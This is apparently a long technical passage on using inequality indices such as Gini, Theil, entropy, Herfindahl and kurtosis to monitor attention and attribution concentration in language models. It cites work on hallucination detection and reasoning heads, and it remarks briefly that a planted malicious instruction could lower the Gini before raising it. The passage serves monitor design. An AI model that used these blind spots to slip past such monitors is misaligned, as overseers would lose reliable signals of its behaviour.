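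Consider a head that can attend to 100 tokens and gives the first one 0.7 of its attention. At first it spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the remaining 99 tokens. Later it puts the whole 0.3 on one of them. The last column of the table shows a different change, in which the first token's share grows to 0.925 and the rest stays even:

| Reading | Starting point | Other 0.3 moves to one token | First token grows to 0.925 |
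|---|---|---|---|
| Top-one share | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.925 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Theil index, total | 2.62 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Theil index between the first token and the rest | 2.62 | 2.62 | 3.99 |
| Theil index within the rest | 0 | 4.60 | 0 |

The first change does not affect the top-one share, and it raises the Herfindahl index only modestly because squaring gives the sink most of the weight. The Gini coefficient and the total Theil index rise sharply, but they also rise when the sink grows. The total Theil index has the same value after each change.

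An engineer could see only from the last row that the change happened among the other 99 tokens. Their Theil index rises from 0 to 4.60, and since they hold 0.3 of the attention, they contribute 0.3 × 4.60 = 1.38, which is the entire increase in the total.

A separate Gini coefficient for the 99 tokens would also show where the change occurred, because it would rise from 0 to 0.99. An engineer who only needs to know where to look can therefore calculate any index for each group separately. Finding how much of the total change came from each place requires an exact split.

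The two parts also correspond to different things the head does. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) starts from the observation that the first token's value vector is close to zero, so attention to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. The output is approximately an average over the other tokens, multiplied by the share of attention they receive, which is 0.3 in the example. A growing sink therefore shrinks the output, while a change in how the remaining attention is divided among the other tokens alters which tokens contribute to it.

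A sink can change the summary substantially in real models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the average attention entropy of LLaMA-8B was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. By the chain rule, a single head with these two values would give about 75% of its attention to the first token.

Software will calculate the split incorrectly if it uses the wrong weights. If an engineer weighted the groups by their number of tokens instead of their attention, the 99 tokens would contribute 0.99 × 4.60 = 4.55, which is more than the total of 3.99, and the difference between the groups would appear to be −0.55. Komarova shows that such negative values can arise whenever someone combines the Theil index with population weights, or the mean log deviation with income weights.

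### Separating attention to text from attention to images

In *MAGIC*, Acharya, Oli and colleagues (2026) used separate readings to detect hallucinations (confident answers that the evidence doesn't support) in models that answer questions about medical images. They expected attention to be distributed differently over the text than over the image when an answer was hallucinated.

For each head, they put the attention weights from every answer token to every prompt token in one list and calculated the list's Gini coefficient. They did the same for the image tokens. A logistic regression trained on labelled answers then combined the two coefficients from all the heads into a probability of hallucination. They tested two models, LLaVA-Med-7B and MedGemma-4B, on questions about radiology, pathology and endoscopy images. To label the answers, they used GREEN, an automatic score designed for radiology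 reports, and counted any answer scoring below 1 as hallucinated.

They reported Gini coefficients for the five heads with the most statistically significant differences in each group. In MedGemma, hallucinated answers had a higher text Gini in all five text heads, by 0.035 to 0.049, and a lower image Gini in all five image heads, by 0.017 to 0.028. In one text head, the Gini averaged 0.877 for hallucinated answers and 0.828 for the others. The pattern was weaker in LLaVA-Med, where the text Gini was higher in all five text heads, but by no more than 0.011, and the image Gini was lower in only three of the five image heads. Because the researchers selected the heads for their significance, these differences are probably larger than those in a typical head.

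They then compared their detector with versions that used less information. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Attention summarised | LLaVA-Med, radiology | LLaVA-Med, pathology | LLaVA-Med, endoscopy | MedGemma, radiology | MedGemma, pathology | MedGemma, endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention pooled | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
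| Image only | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Text and image separately | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Pooling gave AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.72, while the separate readings reached 0.89. The full method also beat four other attention-based detectors in five of the six tests, though by only 0.002 to 0.015.

The contrast between text and image explains little of this gain. Using both groups improved on the better single group by at most 0.01, so either one alone carried nearly all the useful information. The comparison may also have changed more than the grouping. Acharya and colleagues describe the pooled version as using the full attention matrix, which has rows for the prompt and image tokens as well as the answer. If they included those rows, part of the gain could come from looking only at the answer's attention.

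*MAGIC* calculates separate Gini coefficients for the text and the image instead of splitting a total into parts. Because both coefficients are scale-invariant, neither shows how much attention the text or the image receives. If the image's share of attention fell from 40% to 4% but the pattern within the image stayed the same, the image Gini would not change. A Theil split would record this change in its between-group part.

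Length could also explain some of the results. Adding prompt tokens that a head ignores raises the text Gini, as in the example of a longer context. Answer length matters too, because each answer token adds a set of weights to the list. Suppose the first answer token gives two image tokens weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.15 and 0.05 because it also attends to the first answer token. Each pair has a Gini coefficient of 0.25, but the four weights together have one of 0.33. Longer answers also have more chances for a mistake, so a classifier might partly be detecting long answers.

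The weak results from pooled attention are some evidence against this explanation, since the pooled Gini also depends on length, but they don't rule it out because pooling can dilute the effect. Acharya and colleagues report no control for length. They could train the same classifier on only the prompt and answer lengths to see how much those predict. They could also average the Gini coefficients of the individual answer tokens, which would remove the effect of combining tokens with different totals.

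### Grouping image tokens by object

*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) groups image tokens by what they show, to detect when a model describes an object that isn't in the picture. A separate segmentation model labels each region of the image with a class, such as dog or sofa, and each image token takes the class that covers most of its area. The researchers then add up the attention to each class and calculate the normalised entropy of the class totals.

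Song and colleagues keep the chain rule's entropy between groups and discard the entropy within them. A large dog may cover 50 tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over them, the token entropy is log 50, or 3.91, which makes the attention look scattered. The class entropy is zero because all the attention is on the dog. They wanted to exclude this kind of spread because it reflects the size or number of objects, not uncertainty about what the image shows.

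For detection, they multiply one minus the class entropy by the total attention to the image. This score is high only when the model attends strongly to the image and concentrates on few classes. They average the score over all heads in the middle layers.

On objects named in descriptions of 1,000 photographs, the AUROC was 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The best of the other methods tested scored 0.749 and 0.747, respectively. Song and colleagues don't report a detection score for the class entropy alone or for the same formula with ungrouped tokens, so we can't tell from these results how much the grouping helped.

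They did compare groupings in a related experiment, where they adjusted attention during generation to prevent hallucinations. Without adjustment, 47.9% of the descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there. This fell to 37.4% when they grouped neighbouring tokens into blocks and to 24.2% when they grouped tokens by class. Randomly assigning a fifth of the tokens to other classes raised the class-based figure only to 27.3%, so small segmentation errors did little harm. The adjusted model also mentioned fewer of the real objects, 68.2% instead of 78.1%.

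The entropy of the classes has the same problem with the number of classes that the entropy of the tokens had with length. If a head divides its attention equally between a dog and a sofa, the normalised entropy is 1 in an image with two classes and 0.43 in an image with five. The reliability score for the first image is zero, however much attention the head gives to the two objects. A monitor that compares images with different numbers of classes could use the unnormalised entropy instead.

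### Splitting unfairness into groups

Researchers in algorithmic fairness adopted exact splits earlier. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) uses the generalized entropy family to measure how unequally a classifier benefits people. A person gets a benefit of 2 for an undeserved favourable decision, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an undeserved unfavourable one. In the paper's example of ten people in three groups, one classifier has an unfairness of 0.2 at α = 2, which splits into 0.025 between the groups and 0.175 within them.

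Splitting the total revealed a side effect of some fairness methods. Speicher and colleagues used an existing method for equalising error rates between white and non-white people to train classifiers on records of criminal defendants. As the unfairness between the groups fell, the unfairness among white defendants rose, and at some settings total unfairness rose too. Someone tracking only the unfairness between groups would have seen an improvement.

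*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same family of measures to compare eight methods for making recommendation systems distribute exposure more fairly among the companies that supply their products. Two of these methods, CPFair and PMMF, had similar mean log deviations of 0.35 and 0.30 on Amazon video game data. With companies grouped by catalogue size, most of CPFair's remaining inequality was within the groups, while PMMF's was more evenly divided between inequality within groups and inequality between them.

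Their results also show why the mean log deviation is awkward when some values are zero. One system gave no exposure to 23 companies, so Li and colleagues added a tiny constant to every value. Raising the constant from a trillionth to a millionth of the average exposure cut the index from 15.4 to 7.9. The same change reversed the ranking of two other methods.

### Choosing the groups

The split depends on how an engineer groups the tokens, although the total doesn't. In the attention-sink example, the Theil index is 3.99 after the other 0.3 moves to a single token. Separating the first token from the rest puts 65% of this total between the groups. If the engineer instead separates the first 50 tokens from the last 50, and the single token is in the second half, only 2% is between the groups, because almost all the unevenness is inside each half.

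Dividing groups more finely never lowers the between-group part of the total. Speicher and colleagues prove this for existing groups divided by a second characteristic, such as racial groups divided by gender. If every unit is its own group, the whole total is between groups. A statement such as "most of the concentration is between text and image" therefore needs a definition of the groups. An engineer who chooses the groups only after an alarm can easily find a grouping that appears to support a favoured explanation. When Li and colleagues grouped the same companies in two ways, the between-group share was often much larger for groups based on past demand than for groups based on catalogue size.

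Li and colleagues also note that the split is statistical and doesn't identify what caused the inequality. The same applies to attention. If one word in the text of an X-ray question starts to receive most of the attention, the Theil index within the text rises, but the cause could be a new prompt template, a change to the model or a different mix of patients. The word might not affect the answer, because attention is only a proxy for reliance.

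## Which part of the distribution should the summary respond to most?

Even with well-chosen groups, a monitor can miss a change because its index barely responds to shares of the size that changed. The transfer principle requires an index to rise when share moves from a smaller unit to a larger one, but it doesn't specify by how much.

### How far each index moves

Suppose a small share δ moves from unit j to a larger unit i. The Herfindahl index changes by:

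(s_i + δ)² + (s_j − δ)² − s_i² − s_j² = 2δ(s_i − s_j) + 2δ²

The last term is negligible when δ is small, so the index rises by about 2δ(s_i − s_j), which depends on the difference between the two shares.

For entropy, the slope of −s log s is −log s − 1. Unit i gains δ and unit j loses it, so entropy changes by about:

δ(−log s_i − 1) − δ(−log s_j − 1) = −δ log(s_i/s_j)

Entropy therefore falls by an amount that depends on the ratio of the shares. The Theil index rises by the same amount.

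The Gini coefficient gives each of the n shares a weight that increases by 2/n with each step up the ranking. If an amount δ moves from unit j's share to unit i's and the ranking stays the same, the coefficient changes by 2δ(r_i − r_j)/n, where r_i and r_j are the units' ranks, counted from the smallest share. For a given δ and n, the change depends only on the difference in rank, not on the sizes of the two shares.

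Consider a list with shares of 0.5, 0.4, 0.0989, 0.001 and 0.0001. The table shows how strongly each index responds, per unit of share moved, to a very small transfer within the top pair and within the bottom pair:

| Index | From 0.4 to 0.5 | From 0.0001 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index (rise) | 0.20 | 0.0018 |
| Entropy (fall) | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Gini coefficient (rise) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

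The Herfindahl index responds 111 times as strongly to the top pair as to the bottom pair, while entropy responds ten times as strongly to the bottom pair. The Gini coefficient responds equally to both pairs because the members of each are one rank apart.

A tiny unit has only a small share, so entropy would fall by only 0.0003 if the whole 0.0001 moved. Small shares matter more when many units have them. Suppose an attention head gives half its attention to one token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others, then changes to spreading that second half evenly over only 200 of them. Entropy falls from 4.15 to 3.34 and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.90, but the Herfindahl index rises by only 0.4%. An engineer who logged only the Herfindahl index would probably not notice that the head had stopped attending to four-fifths of the tokens.

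### Is the Gini coefficient most sensitive to the middle?

Many economists have described the Gini coefficient as especially sensitive to the middle of the income distribution. Gastwirth disputes this in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*, using the rank formula. A small transfer between neighbours in the ranking has the same effect anywhere in the distribution, and a transfer from the richest household to the median one has half the effect of one from the richest to the poorest.

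The disagreement depends partly on what we hold fixed. A $1,000 difference in income usually spans more ranks near the middle than at the top, because most households have incomes near the middle. If we hold the income gap fixed, the coefficient is therefore most sensitive where incomes are most crowded.

Attention weights usually cluster near zero. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the tokens with shares of 0.5 and 0.4 may be one rank apart, while those with 0.001 and 0.0001 are 500 ranks apart. The Gini coefficient would then respond 500 times as strongly to a transfer between the bottom pair as to an equal transfer between the top pair. For long lists like this, it mainly measures how the model weights the many tokens that get little attention.

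Gastwirth also shows that when one household's income rises slightly and all the others stay the same, the Gini coefficient G of a large population falls if that household is below percentile 50 + 50G. Raising one token's relevance score before the softmax has the same effect, because the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. If the Gini coefficient is 0.88, slightly raising the score of any token outside the top 6% lowers the coefficient. When a malicious instruction hidden in a document starts to gain attention, the coefficient could therefore fall before it rises.

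### Setting the sensitivity with a parameter

The families with a parameter let an engineer choose which end of the list counts most. When δ moves from unit j to unit i, the generalized entropy index rises by about:

δ × [(n s_i)^(α − 1) − (n s_j)^(α − 1)] / (α − 1)

At α = 1, the limit is δ log(s_i/s_j), as for the Theil index. For the five shares above, the responses per unit of share moved are:

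| α | Top pair | Bottom pair | Which pair counts more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1,800 | Bottom, 18,000 times |
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.30 | Bottom, 10 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0045 | Top, 111 times |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.000012 | Top, about 91,000 times |

The two pairs would count equally at an α of about 1.3. For lists of the same length, the Hannah-Kay effective numbers produce the reverse of the generalized entropy index's ranking at the same α, so the parameter has the same meaning in both.

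In the Atkinson family, ε corresponds to 1 − α. The index measures inequality only when ε is positive, so the family covers only values of α below 1, which emphasise the bottom of the list. This suits research on poverty, but it is a problem when some inputs have a share of zero. At ε = 1, the formula uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so the index equals 1. The same happens at every higher ε.

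In the credit example, suppose the model stops using recent credit applications and their share of 0.05 moves to income. The Atkinson index rises from 0.134 to 0.284 at ε = 0.5, and from 0.252 to 1 at ε = 1. At ε = 1 it would also be 1 if the model relied only on income, so it can't distinguish a model that ignores one feature from a model that ignores four. This makes ε ≥ 1 a poor choice where zeros are common, as with unused columns or sparse attention. The Hannah-Kay numbers with α above zero have no problem with zeros.

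### Should changes at the bottom count more?

Some economists want a stronger axiom than the transfer principle. Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed in 1976 that a transfer across a given income gap should matter more among poorer people. In 1987, Shorrocks and James Foster developed this idea into an axiom called transfer sensitivity. Under this axiom, inequality must fall when an equalising transfer among poorer people is combined with a disequalising one among richer people that keeps the variance the same.

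Suppose four features have shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.01 moves either from the smallest to the second smallest or from the second largest to the largest. The two shares start 0.1 apart in both cases. Transfer sensitivity requires a larger rise in the first case. The Theil index satisfies this, rising by 0.0077 in the first case and 0.0032 in the second. The Herfindahl index fails because it rises by 0.0022 in both. Generalized entropy indices satisfy transfer sensitivity when α is below 2, and respond more to transfers between larger shares when α is above 2. The Gini coefficient fails because its response depends on how many features lie between the two involved in the transfer.

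The case for this axiom, like the welfare case for the transfer principle, doesn't carry over to attributions. An engineer who fears that one input will dominate has good reason to prefer an index that violates the axiom, while one who fears that the model is neglecting minor evidence might want an index that satisfies it.

### When Lorenz curves cross

These choices can change the ranking of two lists only when their Lorenz curves cross. Suppose model A has shares of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and model B has 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The smallest two features hold 0.24 of the total in A and 0.10 in B, so A's curve is higher at that point. The smallest three hold 0.36 in A and 0.55 in B, so B's curve is higher there.

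| Index | Model A | Model B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-one share | 0.64 | 0.45 | A |
| Herfindahl index | 0.453 | 0.410 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 0.39 | 0.40 | B |
| Entropy (lower is more concentrated) | 1.049 | 1.018 | B |

The two patterns could indicate different failures. In A, one input outweighs all the others together, so a data error or a planted instruction in that input could determine the answer. In B, either of the two main inputs can offset an error in the other, but the model gives almost no weight to the remaining two. If those are the applicant's debts and missed payments, the main reasons to refuse a loan may have little effect on whether the model approves it.

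Transfer sensitivity doesn't determine whether A or B is more concentrated. Shorrocks and Foster proved that when two lists have the same mean and their curves cross once, all transfer-sensitive indices rank the lists the same way only if the list with the higher curve at the bottom has a variance no larger than the other's. A has the higher curve at the bottom but also the larger variance. If A's shares were 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, its variance would be smaller than B's, and B would be more concentrated by every transfer-sensitive index, although A would still have the higher top-one share.

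*Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* recounts how, in 1963, Simon Kuznets compared income inequality with economic development across countries and reached different conclusions with two measures. He explained that the standard deviation of log incomes was especially sensitive to the share of the poor, while the Gini coefficient was more sensitive to the share of the rich.

### Indices built on extremes

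The simplest way to emphasise one end of the list is to use only its extreme values. *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* derives axioms for several such indices, including the ratios of the largest value to the smallest and to the mean, and the share of a top group. The ratio of the largest value to the mean equals the largest value's share of the total multiplied by n, the number of values.

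These indices do not reflect most changes between the extremes. For example, suppose the shares of three features change from 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.24, 0.25 and 0.51. The ratio of the largest share to the mean rises, although the two smaller shares have become nearly equal. But the Herfindahl index falls from 0.42 to 0.38, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.27 to 0.18. One of the paper's axioms requires an index to rise whenever some of a middle unit's share moves to both a smaller unit and the largest one, however small the largest unit's gain.

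Indices based on percentiles can move in the wrong direction. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives the example of the 90/10 ratio, the income at the 90th percentile divided by the income at the 10th. A transfer from someone at the 5th percentile to someone at the 10th can raise the 10th-percentile income and so lower the ratio, even though the poorer person has lost money.

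Extreme-value indices are still useful when data are scarce. *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* found that, on real income data, some of these indices correlated surprisingly strongly with fuller measures such as the Gini coefficient. This may not hold for attributions, because income distributions in different countries have broadly similar shapes, whereas one attention head may attend to a single token and another to hundreds.

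### Choosing attention heads by kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how much of a list's variation comes from a few extreme values. The usual formula divides the average fourth power of the distances from the mean by the squared variance. Because of the fourth power, a value ten times as far from the mean as another contributes 10,000 times as much to the numerator.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used kurtosis to find attention heads that focus on a few sentences of a model's written reasoning. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics questions, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each head, they calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later, took the kurtosis of these figures, and averaged it over the 20 solutions. They called the heads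 with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

The selection was fairly stable, since heads' kurtosis on half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. The 16 highest-ranked heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. These top-ranked heads attended most to sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to sentences in which it calculated.

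To test whether these sentences affected the later reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues had the model rewrite its solution from each sentence onwards 100 times. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences. The average rank correlation was only 0.22, but it was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. The correlation was similar (0.19) when they measured a sentence's effect by blocking all attention to it.

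They also disabled receiver heads and compared the effect with disabling other heads in the same layers. Before any heads were disabled, the model solved 64.1% of a separate set of problems:

| Heads disabled, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference with 512 heads was statistically significant (p = 0.02), which is evidence that the heads chosen by kurtosis matter more than average. But this was clear only when more than a quarter of the model's heads were disabled, and disabling 128 heads had no significant effect. Bogdan and colleagues tested only kurtosis, so another index might have selected heads that were as important or more so.

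Evidence that reasoning training produces this focus is weaker. For Qwen-14B, the most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads in the reasoning model as in the base model, but a similar comparison for a Llama model found no difference. Position also affects a sentence's score. Later sentences score lower because they compete with more earlier ones for attention, but this is offset to some extent because they are closer on average to the sentences that follow them. The researchers' exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidated their findings.

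Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) later adopted the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They use kurtosis to find influential sentences and delete some of them from published reasoning, which makes it harder for others to train a copy of the model. They also compared how a DeepSeek model and a smaller Llama model ranked the sentences in the same solutions, using each model's own receiver heads. On mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.70 before the Llama model was trained on the DeepSeek model's reasoning and 0.78 afterward. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect the text or the position of the sentences rather than anything specific to the model that wrote them.

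### Which axioms kurtosis breaks

Kurtosis is a poor measure of concentration by economists' standards because it fails the transfer principle. If four units have shares of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, moving 0.10 from one of the equal units to another gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which is more uneven. The Herfindahl index rises from 0.28 to 0.30, but kurtosis falls from 2.33 to 1.64.

Kurtosis also doesn't depend on how large a spike is. If 143 sentences receive equal attention and one receives more, kurtosis is 142 whether that sentence gets twice as much as each of the others or a thousand times as much. It is also 142 if the head gives that sentence no attention and the others equal attention. If two sentences stand out equally, kurtosis is only 70.

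The usual formula for kurtosis is scale-invariant and replication-invariant, but it fails two of the other criteria that Hurley and Rickard used for sparse signals. Adding the same amount to every value should lower the index, but it leaves kurtosis unchanged. Adding a zero should raise the index, but adding a zero to the list 1, 1, 1, 0 lowers kurtosis from 2.33 to 1.17.

Hurley and Rickard tested a version of kurtosis that doesn't subtract the mean, which equals the Herfindahl index of the squared magnitudes. This version does fall when every value rises by the same amount, but it fails replication invariance and ignores added zeros. It also fails the transfer principle, since changing 0.3, 1, 2 to the more even 0.31, 0.99, 2 raises it from 0.656 to 0.659. In one experiment, as they gradually replaced ones with zeros in a list, the measure barely changed until the list was quite sparse,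 then rose steeply.

These failures did less harm in *Thought Anchors* than they might in a monitor. The paper compared heads on the same solutions, so every head's list had the same length, and its plots show attention with tall upward spikes. A monitor that tracked one head's kurtosis over time would also need the top-one share to show whether a spike was large enough to matter.

### What one extreme score does

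An index that responds strongly to large values also responds strongly to large errors. Cowell and Victoria-Feser (1996), in *Robustness Properties of Inequality Measures*, warn that contaminated data can severely distort both an inequality measure and its apparent changes over time. They analysed this distortion using the influence function, which describes how much an index changes when a very small fraction of the data takes a particular value.

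As a value z becomes very large, its influence on the index grows roughly in proportion to z² for the generalized entropy index at α = 2 and to z log z for the Theil index. It grows in proportion to z for the Gini coefficient and the mean log deviation.

Suppose 100 tokens all have an attribution of 1, and an error changes one of them to 20. The Hannah-Kay effective numbers, all of which were 100 before the error, become:

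| α | Effective number after the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 90 |
| 1 (from entropy) | 72 |
| 2 (from the Herfindahl index) | 28 |
| Very large (from the top-one share) | 6 |

Extreme values also make it harder to estimate inequality from a sample. In *Income distribution and inequality measurement* (2007), Cowell and Flachaire found that such values can strongly affect estimates and statistical tests, especially when very high incomes are relatively common. Standard bootstrap methods, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, did not solve the problem. Fitting a statistical model to the highest incomes greatly improved the results, even for the indices that economists consider most sensitive to extremes.

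This remedy has limited use for a single list of attributions. Five features are far too few to fit a model of the upper tail. Attention weights aren't a sample, because the software records the weight of every token the head can read. An extreme weight is therefore normally a real property of the head, although it may only be an attention sink.

The extreme value may also be what the monitor is meant to detect. An economist who finds one income a thousand times larger than the rest may suspect a misplaced decimal point and remove that income. But if an engineer removes the largest attribution from every list, the monitor can no longer detect that a model depends on a single token. For attribution methods that use random sampling, it is better to repeat the calculation with a new random seed, treat a spike that disappears as probable noise, and investigate one that remains.

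### Reporting several effective numbers

An engineer doesn't have to choose a single α. Ecologists often plot the effective number of species against α and call the result a diversity profile. The same plot works for attributions. The table gives profiles for models A and B and for two attention heads. The first head gives half its attention to one token and spreads the rest over 999 others. The second divides its attention equally among four tokens.

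| List | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 3.38 | 2.85 | 2.21 | 1.56 |
| Model B | 4 | 3.20 | 2.77 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Head with one main token | 1,000 | 532 | 63 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Head with four equal tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two heads have the same effective number at α = 2, so an engineer who logged only the Herfindahl index couldn't tell them apart, even though their profiles look very different. A profile is flat when all the units in use have equal shares, and steep when there are a few large shares and a long tail of small ones. The profiles of models A and B cross at an α of about 1.25, so the ranking of the two models depends on whether the chosen index has an α below or above that value.

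The numbers at α = 1, α = 2 and very large α are usually enough, and they require only the entropy, the Herfindahl index and the top-one share. Setting an alarm on all three can cause more false alarms, up to 3% of readings if each threshold has a rate of 1%. An engineer can avoid this by deciding in advance which number best matches the failure they fear, setting an alarm on that one, and using the others only to investigate. The top-one share is suited to detecting one dominant input, and entropy to detecting that the model has stopped using many minor ones.

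A monitor can also store the whole Lorenz curve, or its height at perhaps ten points, and trigger an alarm only when the new curve is below the baseline at some points and above it at none. Every index that satisfies the four income axioms would show that the list has become more uneven, so the alarm wouldn't depend on the choice of α. With only ten points, the monitor could miss a crossing between two of them. The alarm would also not go off for a change from model B to model A, in which the largest share rises from 0.45 to 0.64, because the curves cross. An engineer who worries about a single dominant input would still need a separate threshold for the top-one share.

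## How should readings from many inputs, heads and layers be combined?

An alarm needs a single reading, but a monitor collects a separate list for every applicant, or for every attention head at every token. An engineer can calculate an index for each list and average the results, or average the lists and calculate the index once. The two methods can give very different numbers.

### The average of an index and the index of an average

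Suppose a model has four features and we collect its attributions for four inputs:

| Pattern | Average Herfindahl index | Herfindahl index of the averaged shares |
|---|---|---|
| Each input relies wholly on a different feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| All four inputs rely wholly on the same feature | 1 | 1 |
| Each input relies equally on all four features | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average index alone doesn't distinguish a model that always uses one feature from a model that uses a different one each time. The index of the averaged shares alone doesn't distinguish that second model from one that always uses all four features.

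For each feature, the average of its squared shares minus the square of its average share is the variance of that share across inputs. Adding this up over the features gives:

average Herfindahl − Herfindahl of averaged shares = Σ_i variance of s_i

When the model relies on a different feature for each of four inputs, every feature has a share of 1 for one input and 0 for the other three. Each feature's share has a variance of 0.1875, and the four variances add up to 0.75. This is the difference between the average of the four Herfindahl indices, which is 1, and the index of the averaged list, which is 0.25. A variance can't be negative, so averaging the lists first never gives a higher Herfindahl index than averaging the indices. The same is true of the Gini coefficient and the top-one share when the lists have equal lengths.

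Averaging has a less predictable effect on effective numbers. The shares (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) have effective numbers of 1 and 1.47, which average 1.235. The averaged shares, (0.9, 0.1), have an effective number of 1.220, so averaging the shares first makes reliance look slightly more concentrated than averaging the effective numbers does. An engineer can avoid this by averaging the Herfindahl indices and then taking the reciprocal.

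### The gap for entropy

Let input k have weight π_k, where the weights add up to 1, and let s_ki be the share of feature i for that input. The averaged share of feature i is m_i = Σ_k π_k s_ki. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the inputs' shares from the averaged shares is:

Σ_k π_k Σ_i s_ki log(s_ki / m_i)

The logarithm splits into log s_ki − log m_i. The log s_ki terms add up to minus the average entropy. In the log m_i terms, summing π_k s_ki over the inputs gives m_i, so these terms add up to the entropy of the averaged shares. The divergence is therefore:

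H(averaged shares) − Σ_k π_k H(shares for input k)

The entropy of the averaged shares minus the average entropy of each input's shares is the general Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) derives from the concavity of entropy. It is zero only when every input has the same shares, so it measures how much the attributions vary between inputs. For lists of equal length, the same subtraction using the Theil index gives the same value with the opposite sign.

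Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo (2008), in *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, describe the gap as mutual information. If we pick an input at random and then pick one of its features with probability equal to that feature's share, the gap is how much knowing the input tells us about the feature. They also note that no single list has a smaller average divergence from the inputs' shares than the averaged list.

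If the inputs are weighted equally, the gap can't exceed the logarithm of the number of inputs. For four inputs the limit is log 4, or 1.39, and the gap reaches it when the model relies on a different feature for each input. Gaps are therefore comparable only between batches of the same size. Random errors in the attributions make the gap positive even when the model treats every input alike.

How much each applicant counts in the average depends on whether the engineer converts scores to shares before or after averaging. Suppose nine applicants each have a total attribution magnitude of 2, spread evenly over five features, and a tenth has a total of 18, all on income. Averaging the shares gives income 0.28. Averaging the raw magnitudes and then converting them gives income 0.60, because the tenth applicant accounts for half of the total magnitude. Averaging the shares weights applicants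 equally, which is better for checking how the model treats a typical applicant.

### Features that dominate everywhere, rarely or for one group

A high index for the averaged shares reveals a feature that dominates everywhere, but the index is nearly useless for finding one that dominates only in rare cases. Suppose the credit model spreads its attributions evenly over five features for most applicants, but relies wholly on one of the five, recent credit applications, for a fraction p of them. The average Herfindahl index is 0.2 + 0.8p, while the index of the averaged shares is 0.2 + 0.8p². If p is 1%, the average index rises from 0.2 to 0.208, while the index of the averaged shares rises only to 0.20008.

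The average responds 100 times as strongly, but few engineers would investigate a rise of 0.008. The percentage of applicants whose top-one share exceeds 0.5 would be more useful, since it would rise from 0 to 1%. If the affected applicants were all first-time borrowers, a separate average for that group might reach 1.

Entropy can also show whether the variation follows known groups of users, because the gap splits exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part, much as the Theil index does for groups of tokens. The between-group part is the entropy of the overall averaged shares minus the weighted average of the entropies of each group's averaged shares. The within-group part is the weighted average of the gaps inside the groups. Suppose the model relies wholly on income for half of all applicants and wholly on debt for the other half, so the gap is log 2, or 0.69. The whole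 gap is between regions if the income cases all come from one region and the debt cases from another, and within regions if each region has equal numbers of both.

### When the two readings move in opposite directions

Economists face the same problem when they combine local markets into a national one. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2018), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while average local concentration fell. When a leading firm opened a plant in a new area, it added a competitor there, and local concentration stayed lower for at least seven years. Leaving out the top firm in each industry weakened both trends.

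A model's attributions could behave in the same way. Suppose a model reads 100 kinds of document in equal numbers and relies wholly on a different field in each. After retraining, half of the attribution in every document goes to the sender's name and the other half to the original field. The average Herfindahl index falls from 1 to 0.5, which an engineer worried about dominant inputs would see as an improvement. But the index of the averaged shares rises from 0.01 to 0.25, because the sender's name now affects every decision.

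The economic finding also depends on what researchers count. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales*, which uses census data for 1992 to 2017, reports that local concentration fell for employment but rose for sales.

### Averaging over heads

Averaging lists of weights makes sense only if each position means the same thing in every list. This is true of a feature such as income, but the seventeenth token of one prompt doesn't correspond to the seventeenth token of another. To combine attention across different prompts, the engineer therefore has to compute the index for each prompt and average the results, or first sum the weights into common categories, such as text and image.

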